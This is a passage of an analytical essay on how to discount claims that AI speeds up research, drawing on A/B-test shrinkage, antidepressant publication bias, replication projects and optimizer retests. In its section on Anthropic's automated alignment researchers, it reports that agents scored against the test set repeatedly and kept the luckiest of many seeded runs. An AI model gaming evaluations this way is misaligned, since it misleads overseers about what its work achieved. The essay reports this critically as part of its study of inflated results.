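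In their 2019 overview, Azevedo and colleagues used a prior with 1.31 degrees of freedom. They used a standard error of 0.0224%, which is typical of a Bing test with 20 million users. They also calculated how good a result must be before a change is worth its cost, and two of the estimates below come from those thresholds. The estimate for the largest gain uses the tail approximation. The last column uses a normal prior that roughly matches the average and variance of the Bing data.

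| Measured gain | Standard errors from zero | Estimate with fat tails | Estimate with a normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.054% | 2.4 | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| 0.081% | 3.6 | 0.050% | 0.031% |
| 0.150% | 6.7 | 0.142% | 0.059% |

The smallest of these results would pass the usual test of statistical significance, but four-fifths of it is probably luck, while almost all of the largest result is real. An analyst who used the normal prior would overestimate the smallest effect by a factor of two and put the largest at less than half its true size.

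Research may be like this too, with a few ideas producing most of the progress. Suppose that in the laboratory example, 19 projects in 20 are as before, but the twentieth comes from a group with the same average saving and a standard deviation of 15 points. The estimate for the 15% claim rises only from 6.7% to 8.6%, because it is still probably an ordinary project that got lucky. But a claim of 30% is almost certainly from the unusual group, and the right estimate for it is 28%, while the simple formula gives 12%. Applying the simple formula to every claim would therefore be roughly right for most projects but would underestimate the most important one by more than half.

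A careful forecaster who shrinks estimates using the wrong prior can end up too low. Kessler tested his correction in simulations where the company had the wrong prior. Shrinkage usually still came closer to the truth than the raw total, but it did worse when true effects varied more than twice as widely as the company assumed.

A result is "very large" only if it is large compared with its standard error. Kohavi and colleagues examined a published test in which giving web buttons rounded corners seemed to raise clicks by 55%. The test had only 919 visits, so its standard error was roughly 26 points and the result was only about two standard errors from zero. In their experience, such changes typically move results by less than 1%. Shrinkage with m = 0 and t = 1% would reduce the 55% to less than 0.1%. They ran three new tests, each with over two thousand times as many users, and measured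 gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none clearly different from zero.

Errors can have fat tails as well. Kohavi and colleagues also describe a Wikimedia test in which rounding the corners of a donation box appeared to cut donations by 15%. Staff thought this implausible, and an outside statistician noticed that the software had not been splitting users evenly. The standard error doesn't account for a fault like that, for a model that reports a check it never ran, or for a team that forgets who proposed the method. There is a strong case for believing an extreme research claim only after someone has ruled out such mistakes, which a laboratory can usually do for its few largest claims.

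In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) conclude that a company should run a few large experiments when the distribution of effects has thin tails and many small ones when the tails are very fat, because even a small test can detect a huge success. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that expects most of AI's benefit to come from a few contributions should check many claims quickly before it studies any of them at length.

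### What a laboratory would need

Every formula here requires a standard error for each claim. For a measured result, such as the cost of a training run, the laboratory can estimate it by repeating the comparison several times with different random starting points. The standard error is harder to estimate for a judgment such as "this saved us three weeks". Several people could estimate the saving separately, but their disagreement will understate the error if they all relied on the same summary written by the model.

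Splitting the data can remove the need for a prior. Azevedo and colleagues describe a method that randomly divides each A/B test into two smaller ones and uses the result of one to predict the other. Similarly, an AI laboratory could choose its winners using one set of training runs, then measure and report their savings in a second set. Luck in the first set couldn't inflate the reported savings, but any error common to both sets would remain.

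To shrink a claim, the laboratory also needs results for ordinary projects, because m and t describe the whole group. It can estimate t² by subtracting s² from the variance of the measured gains, which in the example gives 25 − 16 = 9. Fifty ordinary projects would give only a rough estimate. The measured variance could easily be 20 or 30 instead of 25, and the estimate for the 15% claim would then be 4.6% or 8.1%.

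We would learn even less about the tails from fifty projects. If one project in a hundred is a breakthrough, a random sample of fifty will contain none about 60% of the time. Bing could estimate its tails because it had about 1,500 experiments that measured gains in the same way. AI laboratories have many projects but rarely measure them all on one scale. For now, they would have to assume how fat the tails are and report how much their answer changes with that assumption.

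## Antidepressant trials and the missing results

Airbnb and Bing kept records of the changes that failed, so their analysts could correct the measured gains of the ones that succeeded. People outside an AI company usually see only its successes. For years, doctors who read about antidepressants also usually saw only the successful trials. But a government archive held the failed trials too, and researchers later compared its records with what the journals had published.

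A drug company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register the trials it will rely on with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It states in advance which outcome will count and how it will analyze the data, and it submits the results whether good or bad. FDA statisticians check the results against the raw data. The company can't drop a failed trial from this record or switch to a more flattering outcome, but it could do both in journal articles when the antidepressant trials took place.

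*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA records with published results for 12 antidepressants. The FDA records covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published with the same verdict | Published as positive anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
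| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Journal readers would have found 51 trials, 48 of them apparently successful. That is a success rate of 94%, compared with 51% in the FDA's files. For the 11 trials that looked positive only in the journals, the articles highlighted a different result as if it had been the main one, and nine of them left out the planned main result.

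Trials of depression use different rating scales, so Turner and colleagues converted each result to an effect size, the average difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation among patients. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. Missing trials account for a little over half of that gap, since dropping the unpublished trials from the FDA's data raises the average from 0.31 to 0.37. The rest comes from journal articles that reported larger effects than the FDA found in the same trials.

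The unpublished trials still had an average effect of 0.15, and all 12 drugs beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined each drug's trials. Like the claims about Mythos Preview, the published effects were real but too large. The inflation ranged from 11% to 69% across drugs, so a single discount would have fitted them poorly, as it did Amazon's product groups.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with 30 trials of four newer drugs. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published accurately, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The average effect was 0.24 in the FDA's files and 0.29 in the journals, an inflation of 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs. Turner and colleagues think new rules on registering trials probably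 played a major role in the improvement, though lawsuits and bad publicity may also have contributed.

The inflation disappears if one counts only the doses that the FDA unambiguously approved, for which both averages are 0.33. But the FDA approves doses partly because they did well in these trials, so this comparison leaves out many of the weak results. An AI company that checked its published claims only against its successful projects could find the same reassuring agreement.

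### Reading a funnel plot

Usually nobody has the full record, so statisticians have to look for signs of missing studies in the published ones. The most common tool is the funnel plot, which shows each study as a dot. The dot's horizontal position is the measured effect, and its vertical position is the standard error, with the most precise studies at the top. Large studies should cluster near the true effect and small ones should scatter widely on both sides, so the dots form an upside-down funnel. If small studies with weak results stay unpublished, the bottom left corner of the funnel is empty.

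Suppose a drug's true effect is 0.3 in every trial, and the trials come in two sizes. Journals publish every significant result but only one in ten non-significant results.

| | Small trial | Large trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients (approximate) | 180 | 710 |
| Standard error | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Effect needed for significance | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Chance of a significant result | 52% | 98% |
| Average published effect | 0.395 | 0.303 |

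A small trial needs a larger measured effect than a large trial does to be statistically significant, and it often gets one only by luck. Nearly all the large trials are published, and their average measured effect is close to the true effect.

Egger's regression, named after the epidemiologist Matthias Egger, turns the lopsided funnel into a number. It fits a straight line to the published results, giving precise studies more weight:

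published effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

If b₁ is clearly different from zero, the funnel is asymmetric. The line also gives a corrected effect, b₀, which is the effect it predicts for a study so large that its standard error is zero. In the example, halving the standard error from 0.15 to 0.075 lowers the average published effect by 0.092. Extending the line to a standard error of zero lowers it by another 0.092, to a corrected effect of 0.21.

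That is too low, because the true relationship is a curve that flattens as trials get larger. A common alternative uses the squared standard error and gives 0.27 here, much closer to 0.3. But if the drug had no effect, the published excess would be exactly proportional to the standard error, and the straight line would be right. Many analysts therefore start with the plain standard error (a method called PET) and switch to its square (PEESE) if the corrected effect is still clearly above zero.

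Trim-and-fill adjusts the average by making the funnel symmetric. It estimates how many studies on the crowded side have no counterpart on the other, removes them, recalculates the center, and repeats these steps until the count stops changing. Then it puts the removed studies back, adds a mirror image of each, and averages all the studies. The method assumes that the missing studies are the ones with the most extreme results on one side, but journals that filter by significance exclude a different set, including many results close to the average.

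### Recovering the regulator's figure

The FDA's files allow a direct test of these methods. Moreno, Sutton and colleagues (2009), in *Novel methods to deal with publication biases*, tried to recover the FDA's average from the journal articles alone. They first drew a funnel plot with contours marking where results become significant. A gap that follows those contours suggests that results were published or left out based on their significance, while a gap elsewhere suggests another cause. They found severe asymmetry that seemed to depend heavily on significance.

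They then fitted a regression to the journal articles. *Association between Proton Pump Inhibitor Therapy and Clostridium difficile Infection*, a review that later used the same method, describes it as fitting a line that relates each effect to its squared standard error, then taking the line's value where the squared standard error is zero. The regression gave an average effect similar to the one in the FDA's files, so someone without access to those files could have come close to the right answer.

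This is somewhat surprising, because the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients versus 153. But the method relies on small published trials showing larger effects than large ones, as they will when publication depends on statistical significance. The unpublished trials don't have to be small.

The correction analyzed all 12 drugs together, which gave it much more data than analyzing each drug separately. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the published results showed no visible asymmetry for any single drug, although the FDA's files show that the journals overstated the effectiveness of every one. The 51 published trials averaged about four per drug, too few for a funnel plot to reveal asymmetry. Similarly, a symmetric-looking plot of a few AI success stories would not be good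 evidence that the reports are unbiased.

### Modeling what gets published

A selection model estimates how likely each kind of result is to be reported, and corrects the average accordingly. Larry Hedges developed models of this type in the 1980s and 1990s, and Jack Vevea and Hedges extended them in 1995 to studies whose true effects differ. For a study with measured effect x and standard error s, the model uses

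density of a published result = w(x) × f(x | θ, s) / A(θ, s)

Here f is the normal density around the true effect θ, and w(x) is the chance that a result of x gets published. A is the overall chance that a study with that standard error gets published, the integral of w × f over all possible results. The analyst multiplies these densities across the published studies and picks the θ that makes the product largest. Dividing by A corrects for the fact that when the true effect is small, the few studies that get published are mostly ones that overestimated it by chance.

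Of 100 small trials like those in the example, about 52 are significant, with an average effect of 0.416, and the other 48 average 0.176. Journals publish all 52 but only about five of the rest, so the published average is 0.395. That is 32% too high, the same inflation that Turner and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, because the real trials varied in size and some articles changed the outcome. But the example resembles the antidepressant record, where about half the trials succeeded and only 3 of the other 36 were published with their true verdict.

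If the analyst knows that non-significant results have a one-in-ten chance of being published, each published one can be counted ten times. The roughly five that were published then count as about 48, and the average returns to 0.30. The selection model gives the same answer, but a different assumption about w would change its estimate even with the same published average.

| Assumed chance that a non-significant result is published | Estimated true effect |
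|---|---|
| None | 0.24 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.30 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.36 |
| Certain | 0.40 |

The published studies contain some information about w. About 13 of the 100 trials should fall within 0.05 above the cutoff for significance, and about 13 within 0.05 below it. Of these, 13 above the cutoff and only one below would be published, and a drop that sharp is hard to explain except by selection. But the estimate of w then depends heavily on the one study below the cutoff, and by chance there could easily have been none, or three.

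Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, give two ways to estimate w from data. One compares published findings with systematic attempts to repeat them. The other uses differences across many studies of the same question. Once w is known, they provide an estimate of the true effect that is equally likely to be too high or too low, with a range of uncertainty. They applied these methods to experiments in economics and psychology and to research on minimum wages and deworming programs.

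Even a perfect selection model can't show how many studies were run. If every result became half as likely to be published, w and A would both halve and the formula would be unchanged. The data therefore show how much more likely a success is to be published than a failure, but the total number of studies has to come from another source.

The 32% inflation doesn't carry over to other fields because inflation depends on the size of the true effect compared with the noise, and on how strongly journals prefer successes. Neither is likely to be the same for AI research as for antidepressants. If the drug's true effect in the example were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the published small trials would average 0.22, more than double the true effect.

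### Tests of the corrections

Moreno and colleagues tested the method on one literature, where it worked well. *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2020) covers 15 psychology topics for which researchers had both combined the published studies and repeated an experiment at many laboratories, reporting the outcome whatever it was. On average, the combined published effects were almost three times as large as those from the repeated experiments. Correcting the published effects with trim-and-fill, a selection model or a regression on standard errors did not substantively improve the match.

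In *Correcting for Bias in Psychology* (2019), Carter, Schönbrodt and colleagues tested bias-correction methods on simulated studies, where they knew the true effect. They varied the size of the effect, how much it differed between studies, the strength of publication bias, and how freely the simulated researchers adjusted their analyses to get a significant result. No method did well under all plausible conditions. They recommend working out which conditions are plausible for a given literature and comparing the methods that do well under them.

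Much of the contrast is probably due to differences between the two groups of studies. The antidepressant trials measured similar drugs in similar ways, and whether their results were published depended mainly on whether they met the FDA's standard of success. Psychology studies on one topic can differ in method and true effect, and researchers had more freedom to choose what to report. Reports of AI's research contributions are more like the psychology studies, and differ from one another even more.

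### Studies of AI and productivity

Researchers have applied these corrections to experiments on AI and work. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, collected 1,161 estimates from 41 studies of workplace tasks. The simple average was a gain of 26%, and their preferred average, which allows for several estimates coming from one study, was 16.7%. The funnel plot leaned to the right, as it would if weak results were missing. Including the standard error in the regression lowered the estimated gain to 7.4%, but using the squared standard error instead gave 16.7%.

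Coupé and Wu followed the usual rule and kept the higher figure, concluding that publication bias was not a major factor. That figure may be too high, because the version with the plain standard error has a clearly positive slope and fits their data better by the same criterion they used to choose their preferred average. But that version gave too low an estimate in the drug example, so its estimate here, 7.4%, could well be too low. The data don't show which of the two figures is closer to the truth.

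They also report a sign of selection inside the papers. Twenty of the studies gave a percentage gain in their abstracts, and those gains averaged about 33%, while the median of all 1,161 estimates was 14.7%. The two figures don't cover exactly the same studies, but anyone who reads only the abstracts will get a higher number than the results support.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers and found an average effect of 0.33. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code 420 papers comparing people with and without AI on many kinds of tasks, and found an average effect of 0.53. Egger's test showed strong funnel asymmetry in both meta-analyses, but trim-and-fill added no missing studies to either.

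| Meta-analysis | Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupé and Wu | Productivity gain | 16.7% | 7.4% (standard error) or 16.7% (its square) |
| Maier and colleagues | Effect on programmers' productivity | 0.33 | 0.33 (trim-and-fill) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Effect on task performance | 0.53 | 0.53 (trim-and-fill) |

The unchanged figures in the table are weak evidence that nothing is missing. Vaccaro and colleagues write that the trim-and-fill result can't fully resolve the concern, and they included only peer-reviewed papers, which left out any work that never passed peer review.

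Maier and colleagues suggest that their asymmetry may come from real differences between studies. The average effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Laboratory tasks are short and self-contained, and AI may help more with them. If the laboratory experiments were also less precise, the funnel would lean to the right even with every study published. A regression correction would then wrongly lower the average, because the asymmetry would come from a true difference and not from bias.

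Other reviews found less evidence of publication bias. *Assessing the impact of AI on the labor market* combined 371 estimates from 19 studies of productivity, wages, employment and other outcomes, and found no publication bias when it regressed the estimates on their standard errors. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), which is about learning mathematics with AI, averaged over several selection models and regressions. It put the probability of publication bias at 27% and the corrected effect at 0.50, with a range from 0 to 0.72. Such corrections are probably about as imprecise as that wide range suggests.

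None of these averages measures uplift at an AI company today. The studies collected by Coupé and Wu and by Maier and colleagues had all appeared by the end of 2025, and most tested chatbots and code-completion tools on ordinary work.

### A handful of success stories

Suppose a reader wants to correct five impressive stories from one AI company in the same way. Like shrinkage, all these methods need a standard error for each result, which such stories lack. If the reader guesses the same standard error for all five, the dots in the funnel plot lie on one horizontal line, and a regression can't estimate the bias because the results don't differ in precision.

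Reports from AI companies are also filtered differently from antidepressant trials. Statistical significance has a known cutoff, so a selection model can test for a sudden drop in the number of results just below it. People at AI companies share stories about contributions that are large, new or easy to explain, and none of these criteria has a fixed cutoff. Trade secrecy can even remove the largest contributions, which would leave the gap on the right of the funnel plot. A correction that assumes weak results are missing would then move the estimate further from the truth.

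Five cases are also too few to estimate the true effect reliably, even when everything else is right. Suppose the company publishes only significant results, and each has a standard error of 0.15, as in the small drug trials. The selection model estimates a true effect of 0.13 if the five results average 0.37, 0.31 if they average 0.42, and 0.40 if they average 0.46. Chance alone moves the average of five such results by about 0.04, so it could easily produce any of these three averages.

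AI's contributions probably also vary a lot. A model may save 90% of the time on a debugging task that takes an afternoon and 10% on a project that takes six months. If people time the short tasks casually and the long projects carefully, the large savings will have large standard errors. The regression then estimates the saving on long projects. That could be useful, but it isn't the average saving, and it leaves out the short tasks, where AI helped most.

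For antidepressants, the surest correction came from a list of trials compiled before anyone knew their results. An AI company could keep a similar list by logging each research project when it starts, along with what would count as success and what people expect to do without AI. Later, the company could look up every project on the list, or a random sample.

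## Repeated studies in science and machine learning

Researchers used the FDA's archive to find which antidepressant trials the journals had left out. Most fields have no such archive, but researchers can check a published result by repeating the study. Several large projects have done so since 2015. They report two numbers, and people often use one or the other to adjust claims in other fields downward. The success rate is the share of repeated studies that agree with the original by some criterion. The replication ratio is the effect found in the repeated study divided by the effect originally reported.

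### Five replication projects

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016), Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals. The Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018) describes a project that repeated 21 experiments with samples about five times as large as the originals. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021), Errington, Mathur and colleagues planned to repeat 193 experiments from high-impact papers but completed only 50, partly because the papers described their methods poorly and some original teams didn't share data or materials.

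The newest results come from SCORE, a program of 865 researchers. The Center for Open Science announced them on April 1, 2026, in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, by Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, describes the replication part. The team started from a random sample of papers and repeated claims from 164 of them. Which papers were included depended on whether a willing team could feasibly repeat the study.

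All five projects counted a repeat as a success if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. The table covers only results that were positive the first time.

| Field | Results repeated | Success rate | Replication ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 97 studies | 36% | 0.49 |
| Economics (2016) | 18 experiments | 61% | 0.66 |
| *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 21 experiments | 62% | about 0.5 |
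| Cancer biology (2021) | 97 effects | 43% | 0.15 |
| SCORE (2026) | 164 papers | 49% | 0.42 |

Some repeats of real effects will miss significance by chance, so even a flawless literature would have a replication rate below 100%. If all 97 original psychology effects had been real and correctly measured, about 89 of the repeats should have succeeded, but only 35 did.

Both numbers depend on choices that the table doesn't show. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 different criteria to their repeats and got success rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling the new data with the original data, which partly uses the original result as evidence for itself. In economics, 0.66 is the average of the 18 separate ratios, but dividing the average repeated effect by the average original effect gives 0.59.

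The units matter even more. In SCORE the median correlation fell by 58%, but its square, the variance explained, fell by 82%. Uplift has the same problem. Suppose a report says AI made a team twice as fast, and a careful retest finds 1.5 times as fast. The retested result is 75% of the claimed factor, 67% of the claimed time saving (33% instead of 50%) and 50% of the claimed gain in speed (50% instead of 100%). So a borrowed ratio of 0.5 is meaningless unless we know what it multiplies. For example, multiplying a claimed factor of 1.5x by 0.5 would give 0.75x, a slowdown.

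### Effects that shrank and effects that were never there

Suppose a laboratory has ten claims, each of a 10% saving in training cost, and retests them all. Three situations would give almost the same replication ratio.

| | All real, but half as large | Half real, at full size | Seven real, at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average true saving | 5% | 5% | 4.9% |
| Replication ratio | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
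| Expected successes, precise retests | 10.0 | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| Expected successes, noisy retests | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The precise retests have a standard error of 1 percentage point, and the noisy ones 3 points. Noisy retests succeed least often when every claim is real, because a true saving of 5% often fails to reach significance. A low success rate can therefore mean that the claims were false or exaggerated, or that the retests were too small.

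The laboratory needs only the replication ratio to estimate the average saving across all ten claims. Multiplying by the success rate as well would count the false claims twice. If half the claims are real at full size, the true average is 5%, but 10% × 0.5 × 0.5 gives 2.5%.

The ratio is a poor guide to any single claim, though. If half of the claimed 10% savings are real at full size and the rest are zero, the average saving is 5%, but each project saves either 10% or nothing. A laboratory deciding whether to build on one of these projects needs to know which.

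The actual projects found a mixture. For the *Nature* and *Science* experiments, the researchers estimated that 67% of the original findings were true and that the true effects were 71% as large as first reported. Multiplying the two gives 0.48, close to the measured ratio. In economics, four of the 18 repeats found effects close to zero. If those four count as exactly zero, the other 14 must have kept about 85% of their original size on average to produce the overall 0.66. (That is probably a little high, because setting aside the four worst results afterward is also a form of selection.)

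It is also partly possible to predict which results will replicate. In psychology, 63% of the results with the strongest original evidence (p < 0.001) replicated, compared with 18% of those that had barely reached significance. Surprising results replicated less often, so stories that spread because they are surprising are probably less reliable. Researchers who bet on the *Nature* and *Science* experiments beforehand predicted 18 of the 21 outcomes correctly. Bettors in economics did less well, expecting 75% of results to replicate when 61% did. A laboratory could still easily collect such predictions from staff who had no part in a project, and use them to decide how much to discount each claim.

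### Training methods against a fair baseline

Machine learning experiments are a closer parallel for claims about AI research than studies of mice or students are. They are usually easier to repeat, and unfair comparisons are often a bigger problem than chance.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues tested published changes to the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Many brought no improvement when tested in a shared setting. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeats this with 20 newer changes on a model of 1.2 billion parameters, and with ten of them at 3 billion. Most failed again, and only two passed a strict statistical test at the smaller size. One of those two trained unstably in all three runs at the larger size.

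An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. AdamW has been the standard one for years, but developers of alternatives have often claimed that theirs train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) retested ten of them at four model sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, and with different amounts of training text. They measured speed by how much text a model needed to reach a given quality.

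Every optimizer has settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model. Wen and colleagues tuned these separately for every optimizer, changing one setting at a time until no change helped. They did this for models with up to about half a billion parameters and extrapolated the settings to the largest size.

| Optimizer | Claimed speed | At 0.1 billion parameters | At 1.2 billion parameters | Share of claimed gain left |
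|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soap | 1.4x | about 1.3x | about 1.1x | 25% |
| Muon | 2x | about 1.3x | about 1.1x | 10% |

The last column compares gains in speed, so 1.1x counts as a gain of 10%. Most of the drop in Muon's speedup already appears at the smallest model size, which suggests that it comes from how the optimizers were compared, not from scale. Several papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Tuning the learning rate in that recipe could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. A rival optimizer could therefore seem to double training speed without being any better than a tuned AdamW.

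Repeating the original experiment would not have exposed AdamW's bad learning rate, because every repeat would have used it and the rival would have won each time. Shrinkage wouldn't have helped much either, since the repeats would have agreed closely, and shrinkage changes an estimate little when its standard error is small. Errors in these comparisons don't average to zero, because people tune their own method more than the one they hope to beat.

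A retest can also be unfair. Wen and colleagues discuss another group's comparison, in which Muon lost to two optimizers that Wen's group had found weaker or hadn't tested. They attribute most of the disagreement to the other group's smaller batches (a batch is the text a model processes before each update). Wen's group also tuned Muon more thoroughly. Which optimizer wins depends partly on the hardware and on who does the tuning, so a method that fails in one laboratory may still help in another. Even a 1.1x speedup would cut the text needed for a training run by about 9%, and the developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 adopted a variant of Muon.

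### The automated alignment researchers

People invented those methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported a study in which AI agents invented the methods, followed by tests of whether they worked elsewhere.

The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, worked on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels examples, a stronger model trains on those imperfect labels, and researchers measure how much of its potential the stronger model reaches. It stands in for the problem of humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is

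performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If those are 60%, 75% and 80%, the score is 0.75.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23 on a set of chat tasks. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000. The effort was unequal, since two people cannot work 800 hours in a week, but a laboratory could easily afford the extra hours at $22 per agent-hour.

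Anthropic then moved the agents' two best methods to other tasks. The top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. These results matter because the agents had been able to submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the study, that this effectively let the agents tune against the test set. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. Such luck would not have carried over to mathematics, so the 0.94 is good evidence that the top method's improvement was real.

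When researchers tried one method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, it gained only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. According to the technical report, this method had scored 0.78 in the original search, well below the winner's 0.97, although Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method. The study therefore shows that one good method didn't help in one trial, not that the best method failed at production scale. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that their way of drawing out the model's judgments was too crude.

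A later study by Anthropic had better results. Claude searched for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen during the search, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 5 then worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

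In that last test, the agent searched on the large model itself, so its method didn't have to carry over from a small one. This avoids the step where the April study failed, but each experiment uses more computing power. Anthropic didn't check whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

### Other improvements found by AI

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, show how much the result of a comparison can depend on when in training it is made. They had AI agents improve a program that trains a small language model for ten minutes, then ran six of the winning programs and the original for an hour each. All six were ahead of the original after 30 minutes but behind it after 60. At the 30-minute mark, they had needed 28.5% to 43.3% less training time, text or updates than the original to reach the same quality, depending on what each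 was designed to save.

At least part of the reason was that the agents had tuned the learning rate schedule for a short run. The learning rate had reached zero after about 24 minutes in one program and had fallen to 2% of its starting value after about 27 minutes in another, so the models could learn little in the second half hour. The 30-minute savings may also be overstated. Wen and colleagues warn against comparing models partway through training, because a falling learning rate can temporarily change which one is ahead.

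The ideas in these programs did better than the programs themselves. Chen and colleagues gave an agent a collection of the earlier agents' discoveries and let it choose, change and combine them in a new search, with an hour of training per run. The resulting model beat the original at the same size, with an error of 0.911 bits per byte of text against 0.930. Retesting only the six programs at 60 minutes would have given a success rate of zero and missed this improvement.

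Changing the size of the model or the task can also reverse a finding. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that designed image classifiers, first with 5.8 million parameters and ten image classes, then with 22 million parameters and a hundred classes. Mixup, a technique that blends training images, made the small classifier worse by 0.68 percentage points and the large one better by 0.77. The agent carried its old settings into the new task and rechecked them only when a person prompted it.

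Other findings carry over in weaker form. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) used an automated search to choose training data for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then retested seven of the search's recipes on a model with 7 billion. The top two recipes swapped places, and the third fell to fifth. One recipe's lead over another shrank from 5.9 points to 0.1.

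*Athanor* (2026) reports a clearer success. A team of AI agents trained a raw language model into a general assistant about as good as the one the model's developer had released, and the result held on tests kept out of the search.

In all these cases, the team that ran the search also ran the retest. This is much better than no retest, but it lets people with an interest in the result choose the baseline. In none of these studies did outsiders retest a whole group of AI-found methods against a baseline they had tuned themselves, as Wen and colleagues did for optimizers.

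### From published retests to a laboratory's own claims

There is good reason to discount a laboratory's internal claims less than published ones, because staff share code and run it daily, so a change that doesn't work at all won't last long. The Center for Open Science reports that SCORE's researchers could precisely reproduce only about half of the published claims they checked by running the same analysis on the same data. A laboratory with one shared codebase should be able to reproduce its own results much more often.

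Laboratories can also test promising methods at successively larger sizes and drop those that stop working. A method used in a finished model has then passed retests that most published methods never undergo, so the discount should depend on how much of this testing a method has passed. Claims made in the first weeks of a new model, like those about Mythos Preview, have had little time to be proved wrong.

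Published optimizers may also be weaker on average than the ones companies use, because companies may keep their best training methods secret. A discount estimated from the public literature would then be too large for the methods companies have adopted.

Daily reruns don't fix a weak baseline, though. Suppose an AI agent reports a method that cuts the cost of training a small model from 100 to 70, a saving of 30%. If someone then tunes the old method properly and gets its cost down to 80, the new method saves only 12.5%, and perhaps less on a larger model.

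The right figure for an uplift estimate depends on what the laboratory would have done without AI. If its main training runs already used well-tuned settings, the 30% is an artifact of the small experiment and the gain is at most 12.5%. If nobody would have tuned the old method, the laboratory saves 30%, even though more than half of the saving comes from ordinary tuning. An uplift estimate measures what the AI's work changed, including the tuning of a neglected setting, whereas a paper-style comparison tests whether the new method is better.

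Small-scale tests can also miss gains. An agent that tried mixup only on the small classifier would have rejected it, and nobody would have reported a contribution. Wen, Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that ideas involving reinforcement learning, which mostly failed on their small models, might work on more capable ones. To find such cases, a laboratory would have to retest some ideas it dropped after small experiments.

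If a speed-up was measured once, on a small model and against inherited settings, the optimizer results suggest counting perhaps 10% to 25% of the claimed gain until someone retests it. That range comes from two optimizers at one model size, so it is a starting point, not a measured rate for AI-found methods. Most of the discount no longer applies once a method has survived a fair comparison at full scale. It is still uncertain how much of the credit belongs to the AI and how soon people would have found the method without it.

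Replication ratios from psychology or optimizer studies don't apply to much of what AI does in a laboratory. When Claude found out why training jobs were crashing, for example, staff could see whether the crashes stopped. The estimate that the diagnosis would otherwise have taken two to three days is doubtful, and checking it requires a comparison with people doing similar work without AI.

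## AI attempts on lists of open mathematics problems

When a company announces that its AI has solved an open mathematics problem, outsiders rarely learn how many other problems the AI tried. The Erdős problems are a partial exception, because anyone can look up the whole list. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that numbers each problem and marks it as open or solved. The site had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones by August 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

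The list provides a denominator only if someone runs an AI system on all of it, or on a part chosen beforehand, and reports every outcome. A few groups have done this.

### Ten solutions that already existed

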